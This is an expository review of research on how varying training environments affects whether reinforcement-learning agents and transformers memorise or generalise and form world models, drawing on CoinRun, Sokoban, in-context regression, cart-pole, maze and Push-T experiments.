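A label such as "buzzsaw detector" is only a person's guess about what a feature does. Hilton and colleagues tested two of these guesses by editing the network's weights by hand. If a feature corresponds to a direction v in the layer's activations a, the edit makes the next layer receive

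a − v (v · a) / (v · v),

which removes the part of the activations along v and leaves the rest. If the label is right, the edited agent should start running into buzzsaws and otherwise play as before. The researchers tested each version on 10,000 levels and recorded the percentage that it failed by cause:

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
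| Original agent | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Failures from buzzsaws rose more than thirtyfold while other failures hardly changed. The second edit's effect was a little less specific, perhaps because enemies can turn around. These results are much better evidence than the ratings, because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the pictures. The feature carried information about buzzsaws, and the agent used it to avoid them.

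Making the buzzsaws invisible caused failures on 32.20% of levels (last row of the table), so the edit had only about 39% of that effect. Repeating the procedure raised this to roughly 50% before it began to damage other abilities. The network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the procedure missed.

Hilton and colleagues made these edits only in the agent trained on unlimited levels, so the results support the method of reading features but don't test the effect of variety. A test of variety would make the same edits in agents trained on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 levels, and measure how much each edit increases the intended kind of failure compared with all other kinds. If the 100-level agents relied on memorised timings, no single edit should make them fail specifically at buzzsaws. This experiment would take little more work than the original and would not need raters.

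### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues proposed a general explanation for their results, which they called the diversity hypothesis. It holds that, at a given level of abstraction, interpretable features tend to arise if the training distribution is diverse enough at that level, and only if it is. ("Level" here has nothing to do with levels of a game.)

A level of abstraction is how coarsely one describes the game. At a low level, CoinRun consists of patches of colour, in a few visual patterns that the game reuses. At a middle level, it consists of an arrangement of objects, which the level generator randomises. At a high level, it consists of a few rules that are the same in every game level, such as how the player jumps and what happens when it touches an enemy. The researchers found interpretable features only in the third of the five convolutional layers, where the network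 located objects. The earlier layers seemed to contain memorised combinations of colours, and the later ones contained mixtures of objects that the researchers couldn't decipher.

The argument for "only if" is that a network does not need to develop general features when it can succeed by memorising. Hilton and colleagues do not claim that "if" always holds, because a feature must also be relevant to the task. They expect it to hold very often because they assume that lack of diversity is usually what prevents networks from generalising. One of their own experiments counts against "if". Retraining the network with randomly generated graphics and added noise did not improve the results of a technique that generates pictures to show what a feature responds to. They suggest that diversity may have to be judged relative to what the task requires, since a player can do well in CoinRun with very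 simple visual shortcuts. They call the overall hypothesis "highly unproven".

Extra levels of CoinRun, like extra mazes, leave the effects of actions unchanged. If the hypothesis is right, we shouldn't expect 100,000 levels to be any more likely than 100 to produce readable features for gravity or jump height. Most Procgen games are similar, with a program that varies the layout, the graphics, and where or when things appear. BossFight is a partial exception, because its program also sets the boss's health and the number of rounds.

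### From detecting objects to predicting effects

The features that Hilton and colleagues found are object detectors, and a network can detect a buzzsaw without being able to predict that jumping now will land the player on it. It could learn directly to jump in response to a certain combination of speed and distance from a buzzsaw.

The value estimate is itself a prediction of how likely the agent is to finish the level. It falls when a buzzsaw appears in a dangerous place, so the network must contain some information about danger. But the estimate only applies if the agent goes on playing as it usually does. It is a single number for the present situation and doesn't distinguish the result of jumping from the result of waiting. The object detectors are at most the inputs that a model of the game's dynamics would need.

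Even the label "coin detector" may be misleading, because coins in CoinRun are always at the right-hand end, next to a long wall. Hilton and colleagues point out that if reaching the end of a level should raise the value estimate by two points, the network could add one point for the coin and one for the wall, or add three for the coin and subtract one for the wall. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent trained on the usual levels and then tested with the coin in the middle. The agent ran to the end and typically ignored the coin, but this problem disappeared when the researchers varied the coin's position in training. A network may therefore detect coins well while the agent heads for something else.

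A network can also contain information that is hard to interpret. Hilton and colleagues say that their most important design choice was to use five convolutional layers instead of 12, because this concentrated the object detectors in a single layer. In a deeper network, the same information might be spread over several layers and get a low rating. The 100-level agents may also encode more about buzzsaws than the raters could see. The ratings therefore don't show whether variety adds information to the network or only arranges it more neatly.

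### Sokoban and the test with extra boxes

Sokoban is a better game for testing whether agents look ahead. The player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them, so one push against a wall can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 1,000, 10,000 or 900,000 puzzles, each with four boxes on a 10 × 10 grid. The agents' networks had a memory laid out like the grid but no component for predicting the next state. The larger network had three memory modules and ran them three times before each move, while the smaller network had one module and ran it once.

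After training on 900,000 puzzles for a billion timesteps, the larger network solved 99% of new puzzles. With 10,000 training puzzles, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new puzzles than on the training puzzles, while the smaller network's gap was 33.5 points. The larger network had only about 17% more weights, but it needed about three times as much computation. In this experiment, how much a network could learn from a fixed number of levels depended a good deal on its design. As in some of the other games, agents trained on the smallest set also had a lower success rate on their training puzzles.

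Guez and colleagues then tested the agents on puzzles with more boxes than they had ever seen. With seven boxes, the larger network's success rate dropped by 3.5 points and the smaller one's by 18.5. Memorised solutions can't explain their success, since no training puzzle had seven boxes. It is less clear whether the result indicates a world model. An earlier agent with a built-in component for predicting the game lost 34 points in the same test, so having a predictor doesn't guarantee good results with extra boxes. Nor do good results prove that an agent has a predictor, because a set of local rules about which pushes are safe might also work well with seven boxes.

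They also made the agents wait for up to ten timesteps before the first move. Nothing in the puzzle changed during the wait, but the networks kept running, and they solved about 5% more of a harder set of puzzles. A simpler network whose memory wasn't laid out as a grid didn't benefit. The improvement is hard to explain if the agent just reacts to the current picture, and it suggests that the network was improving some internal plan while it waited.

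Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by behaviour and did not examine the networks' activations, which *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) later did. Their tests with extra boxes and extra time compared kinds of network, not numbers of training puzzles. Running both tests on the agents trained on 1,000 and 10,000 puzzles would be useful. If one agent solved its training puzzles as well as the other but gained nothing from extra time, that would be fairly good behavioural evidence that variety had changed how the agents solve puzzles.

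### Successors and measures without raters

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of seven training sets with better-blinded raters or in another game. Other researchers have used parts of the study. For instance, *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* borrowed the idea of a network with five convolutional layers and trained one on Heist, a Procgen game about collecting keys. It examined that single network in depth and did not vary the number of levels.

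More recent studies offer ways to replace the raters. *DRED* (2024) uses a classifier to predict, from an agent's activations, which training level the agent is in. With 100 equally likely levels, perfect identification scores log 100, or about 4.6 nats of information, and guessing scores zero. The score measures how much the network distinguishes individual levels, which the CoinRun raters could judge only from signs such as features that followed the background.

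Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, connect this quantity to performance. They prove that the difference between an agent's average return on its training levels and on all levels is at most

√(2D² I / N),

where N is the number of training levels, I is the information that the part of the network choosing the moves carries about the identity of the level, and D is twice the largest possible return. Suppose completing a level counts as 1 and failing as 0. With 100 levels, an agent whose activations identify the level perfectly could do up to 61 percentage points worse on new levels. With 100,000 levels, the limit is 3 points. The CoinRun agents trained on 100 levels had a gap of about 37 points, well within the limit. Identifying the level is therefore a serious risk in a small training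 set and nearly harmless in a large one.

Garcin and colleagues also measured information about dynamics in agents trained on Procgen games. They compared a shared network with a pair of separate networks, one for choosing moves and one for estimating value. One measure was how easily two successive internal states can be told apart from two unrelated ones. Compared with the shared network, this measure was 96% lower in the network that chose moves and 324% higher in the one that estimated value. An experimenter who looked only at the network that chose moves might conclude that the agent had learned almost nothing about how the game unfolds.

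This measure does not yet show that a network has a world model, because two successive states come from the same level and a network can recognise them as a pair by the background alone. The value network did carry 35% more information about which level it was in. The experiment also did not vary the number of training levels. Applying these measures to agents trained on 100 to 100,000 levels, with a correction for level identity, would answer the question that the CoinRun ratings left open.

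The latest evidence goes against the earlier pattern. *Witness* (2026) describes training a model by reinforcement learning on fixed levels of several puzzle games, then testing it on held-out levels with the same rules. In one game, the average number of training levels completed rose from 1.19 to 6.44 after ten training steps. The researchers report that gains on the training levels carried over to the held-out ones, and that the gap between the two did not grow with training. They conclude that they don't need more levels and can concentrate on varying the rules. However, their model could already complete some levels of each game beforehand, whereas the CoinRun and Procgen agents had to learn everything from their training levels. A model with that head start may need few new levels because its earlier training was already so varied, and an experimenter would have to count that training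 as part of the variety.

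## Separating the number of environments from their range and the amount of data

When an experimenter adds levels without adding training time, a difference between two agents could come from the extra levels or from the reduced practice in each one. An experimenter can't change the number of environments alone, because

total data = number of environments × data per environment.

When experimenters increase the number of environments, they can hold the total amount of data fixed, or hold the data per environment fixed and let the total grow. An effect that appears in both versions is unlikely to come from the amount of data.

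"More variety" can also mean several things besides more environments. In *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) sort procedurally generated tasks by whether the program randomises the rewards or goals, the dynamics (the effects of actions), or only the observations, such as colours and textures. Within each kind, one can add cases from the same range or widen the range. It isn't obvious whether a network would learn more about how length affects balance from a thousand poles of nearly equal length or from ten poles of very different lengths.

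### A threshold in the number of tasks

The fixed-total design comes from experiments on linear regression. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on sequences of up to 16 pairs (x, y). Within a sequence, y was w · x plus noise, where w was a hidden list of eight numbers, and each w counted as one task. The network had to predict each y from the earlier pairs. The researchers drew M tasks at random, trained only on those, and varied M while keeping the total at 128 million sequences.

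Regression suits this purpose because one can write down the ideal answer in two cases. If the M training tasks are the only ones that exist, the best estimate of w is a weighted average of them,

ŵ = Σ pᵢ wᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−eᵢ / 2σ²),

where eᵢ is the sum of task i's squared errors on the pairs so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. If w could instead be any list drawn from a normal distribution, the best estimate is ridge regression,

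ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy,

where X and y hold the pairs so far and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression needs no list of tasks, so it works equally well on new ones.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks performed like the weighted average and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards ridge regression. When the researchers gave the networks more sequences per task, the effect depended on the number of tasks. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the extra data made the networks rely more on the memorised list, while above it the extra data brought them closer to ridge regression, even though the weighted average would have scored better on the training tasks. An experimenter who tried only 1,000 tasks would therefore have concluded that more data always hurts generalisation.

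The threshold depends on the setup. A smaller network crossed it between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and a penalty on large weights lowered it. It rose to roughly 32,768 tasks when w had 16 numbers and 65,536 when w had 32. A possible explanation is that networks learn the two solutions at different speeds, but testing this requires measurements during training.

### Recognising an environment or learning it

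Regression involves no actions, so it can't show how variety affects a world model. *Context and Diversity Matter* applies the design to simulated environments. The network receives a context, which is a record of observations and actions from the current environment, and predicts the next observation. Its weights stay fixed during the test, so if its predictions improve as the context gets longer, the improvement must come from the context, which the network could use in two ways.

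In environment recognition, the network remembers the dynamics of each training environment and uses the context to identify which of them it is in. Its prediction is

P(next observation) = Σₑ P(e | context) × Pₑ(next observation | current situation and action),

where the sum runs over the training environments e. In environment learning, the network uses the context to work out the dynamics of an environment it has never seen. In its simplest form, this means counting:

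P(next observation) = (times that observation followed this situation and action) / (times this situation and action occurred).

Suppose pressing a button opens a door 20% of the time in one training environment, 80% in another, and 60% in a new environment. If 100 presses in the new environment open the door 60 times, that result is about a trillion times more likely at the 80% rate than at the 20% rate. A network that can only recognise its training environments will therefore predict 80%, however many more times it presses the button, while a network that learns the new rate will predict 60%.

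The researchers derive an upper bound on the error of each method. They measure error as total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two predictions give to any event. (It is 0.2 for the network that predicts 80%.) With a context of length T and E training environments, the bound for recognition is

error ≤ min[ α(E − 1) / (3√T), D ] + B.

The fraction bounds the error from picking the wrong remembered environment. It shrinks as the context grows and increases with the number of environments. The factor α is at least 1 and is largest when two environments are almost identical but differ sharply in a few situations. D, the distance between the two most different training environments, limits how large this error can be. B is the distance between the new environment and the best match in memory, and more context does not reduce it.

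The bound for learning holds with probability 1 − δ once the context is long enough:

error ≤ √( 2 · O · S · A · log(4O/δ) ) / √T,

where O, S and A are the numbers of possible observations, states and actions. This error shrinks towards zero in any environment of that size, familiar or not.

The number of training environments appears only in the bound for recognition, and the size of an environment appears only in the bound for learning. During training B is close to zero, because the network encounters only environments it could have memorised. Adding environments therefore raises the bound for recognition and doesn't change the bound for learning. For example, in fully visible environments with ten states and two actions, with δ = 0.05, α = 1 and a large D, the bound for learning is the smaller one once there are more than about 156 training environments. With 100 states, the threshold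 is about 1,800.

These figures only illustrate the direction of the effect. Both formulas are upper bounds, so the actual errors could be in the opposite order. The recognition bound also adds up the possible error from confusing the right environment with each of the others, which probably overstates how hard recognition is in a large set. Finally, the argument assumes that training converges to whichever method has the smaller error.

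A larger and wider training set usually contains a closer match to any new environment, which lowers B in the formulas, so recognition improves on new environments too. Good predictions in held-out environments are therefore not enough to show that a network is learning them.

### Cart-poles with different physics

In the cart-pole task, a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. The researchers varied gravity, the mass of the cart, and the mass and length of the pole. A narrow range stayed close to the usual settings, and an outer range covered a much larger region around it. For each environment, they trained an agent by reinforcement learning and recorded its behaviour with random noise added. They then trained a separate prediction network on each of five sets of recordings, all 200 timesteps long:

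| Environments | Range | Recordings per environment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Usual settings | 128,000 |
| 4 | Narrow and outer | 32,000 |
| 16 | Narrow and outer | 8,000 |
| 8,000 | Narrow only | 16 |
| 8,000 | Narrow and outer | 16 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix and match its claim that every network had 128,000 recordings. However, the list in the main text gives only 96,000 for each of the two smallest sets. If the list is right, those two networks had a quarter less data than the others. This is unlikely to explain their poor results in new environments, since they still had over a thousand times as much data per environment as the networks trained on 8,000 environments.

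The researchers tested each network on new recordings from the four environments in the second set, on 256 new environments from the narrow range, and on 256 from the outer range. The networks trained on one or four environments failed to generalise to others. The network trained on four predicted those four well and others badly, as one would expect if it was recognising them. The network trained on 16 environments from the full range did about as well as the one trained on 8,000 from the narrow range, so having 500 times as many environments roughly made up for the narrower range. Both did clearly worse than the network trained on 8,000 environments from the full range.

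The experiment did not include a set of 16 environments from the narrow range. Including one would have completed the combinations of two numbers of environments and two ranges, making it possible to test whether adding environments helps more when the range is wide. The broadest training also had a drawback, because the network trained on 8,000 environments from the full range needed more than ten timesteps of context to overtake the one trained on four.

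To distinguish learning from closer matches to remembered environments, the researchers estimated B for 130 new cart-poles by applying the true physics of every training environment to each new one and recording the smallest prediction error. A network that picks a single remembered environment can't do better than this, even with perfect memory. With four training environments, the networks' largest errors were close to B. As the number of environments grew, the largest errors fell further below B.

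This is the study's best evidence that variety produces learning, because it accounts for how similar the training and test environments are. It doesn't quite exclude recognition, though, because a network unsure which environment it is in can blend several memories, and a blend of a short pole and a long one might predict a medium pole better than either. The regression experiments are more convincing on this point, since the weighted average there is the best possible blend, and the transformers beat it on new tasks.

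Training length also mattered. An early checkpoint of the network trained on four environments did worse than the final version on those four, but considerably better on new ones. According to the theory, the network hasn't yet memorised each environment accurately early in training, so recognition works badly and learning has the advantage. That advantage disappears once the memories are accurate.

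### Mazes with equal numbers of frames

The maze experiment separates the number of environments from the length of each recording. A robot with a camera moved through mazes procedurally generated on a 15 × 15 grid. The mazes differed in layout, wall textures, room height, the objects inside and the robot's camera. All four training sets had 320 million frames. Two came from 32,000 mazes and two from 128. Within each pair, one set had recordings of 10,000 frames and the other had recordings of 100 frames.

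The table gives the accuracy of next-frame prediction as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), for contexts of one frame and 10,000 frames. With pixel values between 0 and 1, PSNR is −10 log₁₀(mean squared error), so higher is better, and a drop of 3 means the mean squared error roughly doubles.

| Training set | Seen mazes, 1 frame | Seen mazes, 10,000 frames | New mazes, 1 frame | New mazes, 10,000 frames |
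|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 mazes, long recordings | 18.54 | 26.00 | 17.54 | 21.52 |
| 32,000 mazes, long recordings | 16.80 | 25.05 | 16.37 | 24.65 |
| 128 mazes, short recordings | 19.47 | 21.77 | 18.01 | 19.63 |
| 32,000 mazes, short recordings | 18.57 | 20.48 | 18.45 | 20.31 |

With long recordings and a full context, the network with 128 mazes had 2.8 times as much squared error in new mazes as in familiar ones. For the network with 32,000 mazes, the difference was about 9%. It did slightly worse than the other network in familiar mazes, probably because it had only 10,000 frames from each maze and the other had 2.5 million.

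Variety did not make up for short recordings. In new mazes, the network trained on short recordings from 32,000 mazes did worse than the network trained on long recordings from 128 mazes. Of the two networks trained on long recordings, the one with more mazes did better in new mazes when given a long context but worse after a single frame, so an experimenter who tested only single frames would have concluded that variety was harmful.

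The network trained on 128 mazes still improved by about 4 points in new mazes as its context grew. Perhaps it was recognising features that recur across mazes, such as a texture or a camera angle, rather than whole mazes. Recognition and learning are therefore probably less sharply divided in a real network than in the theory.

The benefit of variety was also smaller for predictions further ahead, which matter most for planning. In separate measurements in new mazes, with 10,000 frames of context, the network trained on 32,000 mazes led by 3.3 points when predicting one frame ahead. Its lead fell to 1.1 points when predicting eight frames ahead with the true actions supplied. The researchers suggest that blur in the predictions compounds as the network feeds them back in.

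The network's memory also limited the effect. The researchers trained the prediction module of Dreamer, a well-known agent with a built-in world model, on the same long recordings from 32,000 mazes. It reached 22.12 in new mazes, compared with 24.65 for their own network. A third design, which sees only the last four frames, reached 17.85. A null result from a network with a short memory would therefore be weak evidence that variety has no effect.

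In another test, the researchers shuffled 20% or 50% of the observations in the context but left the actions in order. Predictions worsened more for the network with 32,000 mazes than for the one with 128. This would be expected if the first network was working out where each action led, because shuffling breaks the link between an action and its result. A network that identifies a maze by its wallpaper can do so with the observations in any order. This evidence is indirect, though, since a network could also need the right order to recognise a layout.

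The effects of training on many mazes carried over to a different simulator. The researchers trained the networks further on 5,000 recordings from furnished houses, then tested them in new houses with 1,000 frames of context. The network first trained on 32,000 mazes scored 21.89, the one first trained on 128 mazes scored 20.94, and a network with no maze training scored 19.74.

All these networks were trained to predict their environments, so none of their world models is implicit. The experiments show what kind of model a network trained this way forms when its environments are varied, but they can't show whether an agent that learns only from reward would form a model at all.

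### Networks trained to act

Wang and colleagues come closer to that question with OmniRL, a network that outputs actions instead of predictions. They trained it on small artificial decision problems with randomly generated transition probabilities and rewards. At test time, the network received a new problem and had to improve by trial and error, using its record of actions and rewards while its weights stayed fixed.

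The experiment on variety used problems with 16 states and five actions, and divided 128,000 training sequences among 100 to 128,000 problems. Gain was how much the network's loss fell as its context grew. A gain of 100% would mean that the network matched the best actions perfectly by the end.

| Training problems | Sequences per problem | Best gain, training problems | Best gain, new problems | Steps to reach 80% on new problems |
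|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,280 | over 81.0% | 17.9% | Not reached |
| 1,000 | 128 | over 65.4% | 38.0% | Not reached |
| 10,000 | about 13 | at least 86.6% | 84.4% | 3,900 |
| 128,000 | 1 | at least 84.5% | at least 84.8% | 5,100 |

(Some values are lower limits, partly because the researchers stopped a run once its performance on new problems began to decline.)

Most of the improvement came between 1,000 and 10,000 problems, the same range as the threshold in regression. Going from 10,000 to 128,000 hardly raised the gain on new problems and made adaptation slower. On its own training problems, the network trained on 100 problems reached an 80% gain after 880 steps, while the one trained on 128,000 took 5,200. Identifying one problem out of 100 is evidently much quicker than working out a problem from scratch. With 10,000 problems or fewer, continued training eventually made the network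 worse on new problems while it kept improving on its training problems.

The type of problem mattered too. Wang and colleagues' program makes valuable states exponentially harder to reach by random moves. They also trained OmniRL on problems from Garnet, an older program that lacks this feature. On new 16-state problems from Wang and colleagues' program, the Garnet-trained network scored 47.8% on a scale from random play to perfect play, while the network trained on their program's problems scored 95.3%. On three versions of a pendulum task, the Garnet-trained network scored 0% and the other scored between 73% and 92%. Both programs can generate unlimited random problems, so randomness alone does not guarantee the right kind of variety.

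The network learns from reward at test time, but the researchers trained it to imitate the best action at every step, having computed those actions from the true transition probabilities. They didn't examine its internals. A network could do well by keeping a running estimate of the value of each action in each state, as the standard method Q-learning does, without storing where the actions lead. The results show that variety makes a network better at learning new problems, but not whether the network uses a world model to do so.

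### Changing only the appearance

An experiment that varies appearance has to keep the physics the same across conditions. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this by recording one pool of physical trajectories and rendering it differently in two conditions. Every trajectory had the same appearance in the first condition, while each had one of 24 appearances (36 in one task) in the second. The actions and physical states were identical in both, so the network had the same data about dynamics.

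The plain network compresses each image into a short code and predicts the next code from the current ones and the action. A second version must also work out which action connects two successive codes. A planner then uses the predictions to choose actions that lead to a goal. This table gives the percentage of goals it reached in four simulated control tasks:

| Task | Plain, one appearance | Plain, many appearances | With action prediction, one appearance | With action prediction, many appearances |
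|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 72.2 | 9.1 | 87.5 | 77.2 |
| TwoRoom | 88.5 | 53.2 | 91.1 | 97.3 |
| Cube | 60.9 | 60.7 | 71.1 | 75.4 |
| Reacher | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

In Push-T, where the agent pushes a block into position, varied appearance made the plain network nearly useless for planning, even though the tests used appearances from training. Shi and colleagues suggest this is because the plain network learns its own codes, so it can make prediction easy by giving different outcomes the same code. For example, pushes of −1 and +1 might be equally common and move the block to different places. If both places get the same code, the network predicts that code perfectly, but the push cannot be recovered from it. The best guess for the push is then 0, with a squared error of 1. Requiring the network to predict actions therefore penalises it for merging the two outcomes.

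The evidence from training fits this account. In Push-T with 24 appearances, fresh probes on pairs of codes explained 80% of the variance in actions for the version with action prediction, compared with 25% for the version without it. Scrambling the action labels during training reduced planning success to 9.4%. The researchers didn't directly measure whether the plain network had merged outcomes.

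The number of appearances doesn't fully describe this variety either. The researchers reassigned the same 24 appearances to the trajectories in three new ways. The plain networks' success in Push-T then ranged from 5.6% to 61.2%, while the networks with action prediction stayed between 74.2% and 78.4%. The way appearances happened to coincide with behaviour evidently made a large difference, so the drop from 72.2% to 9.1% shouldn't be treated as the typical effect of 24 appearances. Experimenters should repeat any such comparison with several assignments.

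Training on 24 appearances also did not teach the networks to ignore appearance. On a new set of appearances, the plain version succeeded 4.2% of the time and the other version 13.4%. Experimenters can't fix a reward-trained agent's trajectories in advance, because those depend on its actions, but they can give the same set of levels either one appearance or many.

### Surface variety and underlying rules

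Environments with different descriptions may require much the same skills. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected 200 kinds of visual puzzle and game and used reinforcement learning to train a model that already understood text and images. They compared ways of choosing a varied training set. Two methods picked environments whose text descriptions or program code were as different as possible. Their own method used another language model to break down recorded attempts into abilities, such as finding the target's position, and chose environments that together covered all 72 core abilities. It also avoided environments that were too similar to each other or whose training updates changed the model's weights in opposite directions.

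The researchers tested the models on 30 kinds of environment that they had kept out of training. Some required a single answer and others a series of moves:

| Choice of training environments | Number | Single-answer success (%) | Score over several moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| Random, balanced across categories | 30 | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| Different descriptions | 30 | 16.3 | 8.3 |
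| Different code | 30 | 18.6 | 9.9 |
| Abilities, ignoring conflicts | 34 | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Abilities, avoiding conflicts | 30 | 21.0 | 12.2 |

Choosing environments with different descriptions was no better overall than choosing at random. Choosing environments with different code, which is closer to the underlying rules, helped more. Zhu and colleagues conclude that variety should be measured by the abilities an environment requires. But without the rule against conflicting updates, choosing by abilities did no better than choosing by code, so much of the method's advantage may come from avoiding interference between environments.

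Zhu and colleagues are unusual in varying the number of environments both with a fixed total amount of data and with a fixed amount per environment. When the total was fixed at 7,680 training samples, performance rose and fell irregularly as they added environments. When every environment had 256 samples, success in held-out environments peaked at 36.4% with 60 environments and fell to 23.6% with 160. Less training per environment can't explain that decline, because the number of samples per environment stayed the same.

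The fixed total does partly explain why training on all 170 available environments gave worse results than training on the 30 chosen ones. With the fixed total, the model trained on all 170 had a single-answer success rate of 17.6% in held-out environments, 3.4 points below the model trained on the 30. With 256 samples per environment, it reached 20.5%, half a point below. On the environments with several moves, the gap shrank from 3.9 points to 2.4.

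Appearance affected training here too. The researchers made a text version of six environments with the same rules. Training one model on all six, instead of one model on each, reduced average accuracy by 1.3% in the text version and 10.7% in the visual version. The study again measured only scores, and the model's earlier training had exposed it to an unknown variety of situations.

### Putting a number on variety

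The best measure of variety depends on what the world model is supposed to contain. For a model of dynamics, an obvious choice is the distance between the transition probabilities of two environments. If a button opens a door 20% of the time in one environment and 80% in another, the distance for that action is 0.6. The 24 versions of Push-T look different but have the same physics, so the distance between any two of them is zero.

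A study of mazes should report both the average and the largest distance between them, along with the number of mazes and the amount of data from each. Two mazes that differ by a single wall have a distance of 1, the maximum, for a step into that wall and 0 for nearly every other step, so their average distance is tiny. Such mazes are hard to tell apart, but confusing them can ruin a long plan.

The distance from each test environment to its nearest training environment is just as important, because it shows how well an agent could perform by recognition alone. The cart-pole researchers could calculate this for predictions. For an agent trained by reward, one could run the best policy for each training environment in the test environment and record the highest score. An agent that scored higher could not simply be choosing the best of its remembered policies.

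## Varying training length and measuring along the way

Even with the same training environments, the choice of when to stop training can reverse an experiment's result. In *Context and Diversity Matter*, the cart-pole network trained on four environments got worse at predicting new ones as training continued. The change can also go the other way. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) describes networks that could answer using either examples in the current sequence, which works for new cases, or information stored in their weights. On a task with sine waves, they relied first on their weights and later on the examples. On a task with handwritten characters, they did the opposite.

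The amount of variety affects how a network's behaviour changes during training. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that networks with few training tasks memorised them immediately, those with a moderate number first generalised and then memorised, and those with many often kept generalising. An experimenter who compared a moderate number with a large number early in training would conclude that variety makes no difference, even though the same comparison much later would show a large effect.

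Cobbe and colleagues trained all their agents for the same length of time, so each final score is one point on a learning curve, and the curves may be quite different. A single measurement can also fall during a shift from one strategy to another. In the classification task of *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), the earlier and later strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences.

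### A threshold that does not depend on capacity

In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) attribute the effect of variety on generalisation to how fast a network learns to memorise and to generalise, rather than to the network running out of room to memorise. They made K items, each a list of 63 random numbers with a random label of +1 or −1. Every training sequence contained 100 labelled items and then repeated one of them without its label, and a small transformer had to predict the missing label. The transformer could memorise all K labels, or it could find the item's earlier copy in the sequence and read off the label.

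New items that have a copy in the sequence test whether the networks copy, and familiar items that have no copy test whether they memorised. Networks trained on well below about 10,000 items memorised and failed on new items, while those trained on well above that number copied and did not memorise.

To explain the threshold, Nguyen and Reddy built a simplified model with two separate circuits whose outputs add up. One copies labels from the sequence and the other recalls them from memory. Training changes a network only as far as it still makes errors, so the copying circuit learns more slowly as the other circuit memorises more labels. Let c(t) be the average probability that the memorising circuit still gives to the wrong label at time t. It starts at about one half and falls towards zero. The effective training time available to the copying circuit is then

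I(t) = 2 ∫₀ᵗ c(s) ds.

An iteration counts in full at the start of training and for almost nothing once memory is nearly perfect. Copying emerges only if the total of I over unlimited training exceeds the time the copying circuit needs. This total was roughly proportional to K^0.7, where K is the number of items, so ten times as many items gave the circuit about five times as long. For example, if the circuit needs 1,000 units and gets 400 with 1,000 items, it would get about 2,000 with 10,000 items. It would get the 1,000 it needs at about 3,700 items.

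This calculation does not involve capacity. In separate tests with up to 50,000 items, c(t) fell fast enough for the total to stay finite, so the memorising circuit could have stored about five times as many items as the threshold. The theory also predicts that the threshold rises with sequence length to the power 1.43, because copying takes longer to learn from long sequences, and the measured exponent was 1.41. This agreement strongly supports the theory, since the researchers had estimated the 0.7 from experiments on the memorising circuit alone.

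Near the threshold, the outcome depends on the seed. The time a network takes to learn to copy varies exponentially with one of its initial settings. In about 250 runs with 9,666 items, the networks either learned to copy fairly early or never did. Averages over seeds are misleading here, because a mean of 75% on new items could come from half the networks scoring 100% and half scoring 50%, which is chance.

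A network that has learned to copy may later lose the ability. Once copying works, few errors remain, so memorisation slows sharply, but it doesn't stop. If training also penalises large weights in the copying circuit, that circuit shrinks as memorisation makes it unnecessary. Without the penalty, copying persists in the simplified model. Experimenters who report whether generalisation lasted should therefore also report the weight penalty.

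### Where capacity does matter

Nguyen and Reddy did not rule out capacity limits in other networks, and a later study from their laboratory found such a limit. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained transformers on sequences from K Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. The network takes no actions in this task, but the task is closer to world modelling because the network has to use a table of transition probabilities.

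The researchers traced two circuits. One learns the environment by counting, which means finding earlier occurrences of the current state and averaging what came next. The other recognizes the environment by condensing the sequence into a summary that identifies the chain, then retrieving stored probabilities. With fewer than about 94 chains, the networks learned recognition without counting first. Between 94 and roughly 7,000, they learned counting first and later switched to recognition. Above 7,000, Gibson and colleagues expect counting to last indefinitely because the network can't store that many chains in usable form.

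The researchers tested the explanation for the lower threshold by changing only the learning speeds. Slowing the counting circuit's learning roughly doubled the threshold without changing what the network could compute. Speeding up memorisation, by giving the network the identity of its chain, raised the threshold about tenfold. The upper threshold is less certain, because they extrapolated it from how long the networks kept counting. That time was roughly proportional to 1/(7,000 − K)². By this formula, counting lasts four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, and 36 times as long with 6,000. A training run long enough to show the switch at 1,000 chains could easily end before the switch at 6,000.

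*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) proposes instead that there is only one solution. On this account, training always moves the network towards memorising, and an unfinished, simplified version of the memorising solution happens to generalise. This is hard to reconcile with the circuits that Gibson and colleagues traced, because their networks attended to matching states while generalising and to the whole sequence while memorising. But on both accounts, a network that generalises now may memorise later.

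### A maze with a shortcut

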